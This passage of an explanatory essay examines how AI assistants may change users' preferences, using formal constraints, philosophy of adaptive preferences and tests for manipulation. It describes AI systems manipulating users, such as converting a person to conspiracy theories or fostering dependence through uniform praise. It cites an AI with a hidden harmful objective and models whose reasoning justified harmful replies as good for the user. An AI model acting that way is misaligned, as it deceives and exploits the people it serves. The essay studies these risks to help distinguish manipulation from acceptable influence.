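Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. Many people would approve of changing Diana but not Bob, yet any rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike.

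Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The most cautious allows only policies that every possible self considers at least as good as doing nothing. This protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch. A fuller description of each case might distinguish Bob's from Diana's, but they doubt that developers could collect all the relevant details in practice.

### Limits on the route

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) adds more description by modeling the person's beliefs separately from their preferences and dividing preferences into layers, from immediate wants to lasting values. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, but only within five constraints. The last column applies these constraints to Bob's conversion.

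| Constraint | What it requires | Bob's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective endorsement | The person, with their final preferences, has little objection to the whole course of events | Passes |
| Inner coherence | Wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much | Passes if his whole outlook shifts together |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | Fails if the limit is tight |
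| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow | Fails if the theories are false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The AI keeps the person's options open when it is unsure what they want | Fails if he stops listening to anyone else |

The first constraint has the form

$$D(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\tau$ is the whole course of events, $\theta_T$ is the person's final preference state, $D$ is how dissatisfied that final self is with what happened, and $\varepsilon$ is the most dissatisfaction allowed. Kanwal and Tran call this reflective endorsement, but it requires less than the informed and careful approval that the term usually suggests. A final self can be ignorant or in a hurry.

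Because this is a limit and not a goal, the AI gets no extra credit for making the final self ecstatic. It could still meet the limit by changing the person who judges, so the other constraints matter too. Epistemic integrity best distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, because his new preferences rest on false beliefs and hers need not.

The main objection is that the results depend almost entirely on numbers that are left unspecified. A high influence limit permits Bob's conversion, while a limit of zero forbids teaching. Bounded influence also measures only the size of a change, not whether it is an improvement. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices are unsettled. They also acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed without the AI is a poor standard when their existing preferences come from something like addiction.

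### Philosophers on changing selves

Philosophers studied this problem long before chatbots existed. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made this the standard example of an *adaptive preference*, one that a person forms because of what they can or can't have. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster holds that the change happens without the person's awareness, to ease the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

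According to the book's foreword, if people's preferences adapted without limit, whatever anyone did would satisfy them. A user who has never had a good answer from an assistant might come to rate mediocre ones highly. In the café example, someone who stayed in their job on reply B's advice may decide that they never really wanted a café, and their later approval of the reply would partly be sour grapes.

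But Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences people form by adapting to their circumstances are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has not made a mistake. So a developer can't discount a preference merely because the user's options shaped it.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) deals with choices such as whether to have a child. People can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about. Paul argues that they therefore can't make the choice rationally in the usual way, by imagining the outcomes and comparing their value.

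A strong reply is that people can treat their future values as uncertain and estimate them from other parents' reports, much as they would a future rent. Paul objects that people who choose by such statistics are no longer choosing authentically. Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only how people can estimate what their future selves will value, not how much those selves should count.

Richard Pettigrew addressed that question in a 2019 book, written after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a later article, describes treating himself as a collective of past, present and future selves instead of a single person. The choice then depends on a weighted sum of what the selves value:

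$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is how good option $x$ is for self $i$, and $w_i$ is that self's weight. Suppose that believing Bob gets weight $w$ and ordinary Bob gets the rest. Over the three steps, believing Bob scores conversion at 300 and being left alone at −300, while ordinary Bob scores them at −300 and 30. Conversion wins when

$$300w - 300(1-w) > -300w + 30(1-w)$$

which means when $w$ is above about 35%. Equal weights would therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

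The result depends mostly on the weights, which the formula doesn't specify. A developer who wants to protect Bob and help Diana must give less weight to a self that manipulation produced, and so must already know which changes are manipulation. The sum also treats different selves' scores as comparable, so a self with more extreme feelings has more influence on the result.

### Three tests for a change

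Some influence is clearly acceptable. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that people can benefit from changing their views for good reasons, and uses "manipulation" only for influence that exploits vulnerabilities or hides its purpose. Three tests might help a developer distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation. Two hypothetical poets, Ana and Tom, have each used an assistant for a year. Ana learned to enjoy hard criticism, and Tom came to depend on praise. Both now rate the assistant 9 out of 10.

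| Test | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Would the earlier self have accepted the process? | Yes, if she wanted to improve and could stop at any time | Probably not, if someone had told him he would come to need it |
| Does approval survive learning how the change came about? | Probably | Probably not, if every poem got the same praise |
| Does approval survive time away? | Yes, if she still seeks out strict editors | Unclear: he may feel relieved or miss it badly |

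The first test is about the process because the earlier self may be unable to judge the result. A year ago Ana couldn't have known what it is like to enjoy criticism, but she could have agreed to receive it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots, similarly argues that influencing people can be ethical if it is done openly, helps them towards their own goals and lets them say no once they understand it. Pettigrew has proposed a stricter condition for nudges, that people should approve of the result both before and after the nudge.

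However, asking the earlier self can prevent real growth. If Ana had hated criticism and wanted only encouragement, she would have refused the process she is now grateful for. Asking the earlier self can also fail to prevent dependence, since Tom might have happily agreed to each of the kind messages without foreseeing how a year of them would affect him.

Learning how the change came about helps in Tom's case because praise is worth much less to him if the assistant would have praised anything. He can see this by his present standards, without returning to his earlier ones. The assistant's criticism of Ana's poems keeps its value when she learns that the assistant chose it to improve them.

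An experiment on disclosure gives this test some support. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI with a harmful hidden objective for advice. For some, the interface named the AI's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. The beliefs of people who saw these disclosures moved 78% less towards the AI's objective than the beliefs of people who saw none.

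But people received those disclosures while the AI was still influencing them. An explanation after a year might come too late, and tastes are harder to give up than beliefs. Everyone in the experiment also talked to a manipulative AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether similar warnings would make people reject good advice from an honest one. The explanation to Ana and Tom should come from the developer's records, not from the assistant, because in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the trained models' written reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

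Time away from a system shows which of its effects depend on continued use. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. But Bob and Diana both return to their old preferences as soon as the AI stops, so rejecting every effect that fades would mean rejecting Diana's exercise along with Bob's conspiracy theories. It could also mean accepting lasting harm, such as a false belief that Tom is a great poet.

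If Tom misses the praise after a month without it, that shows only that he still wants it. The developer should also ask whether he wants to keep wanting it, which is Frankfurt's question about the unwilling addict. Suppose Tom knows that every poem got the same praise, has asked a strict editor what the poems are worth, and still says yes. The developer would then have little reason to call the change manipulation, even though Tom's earlier self might object.
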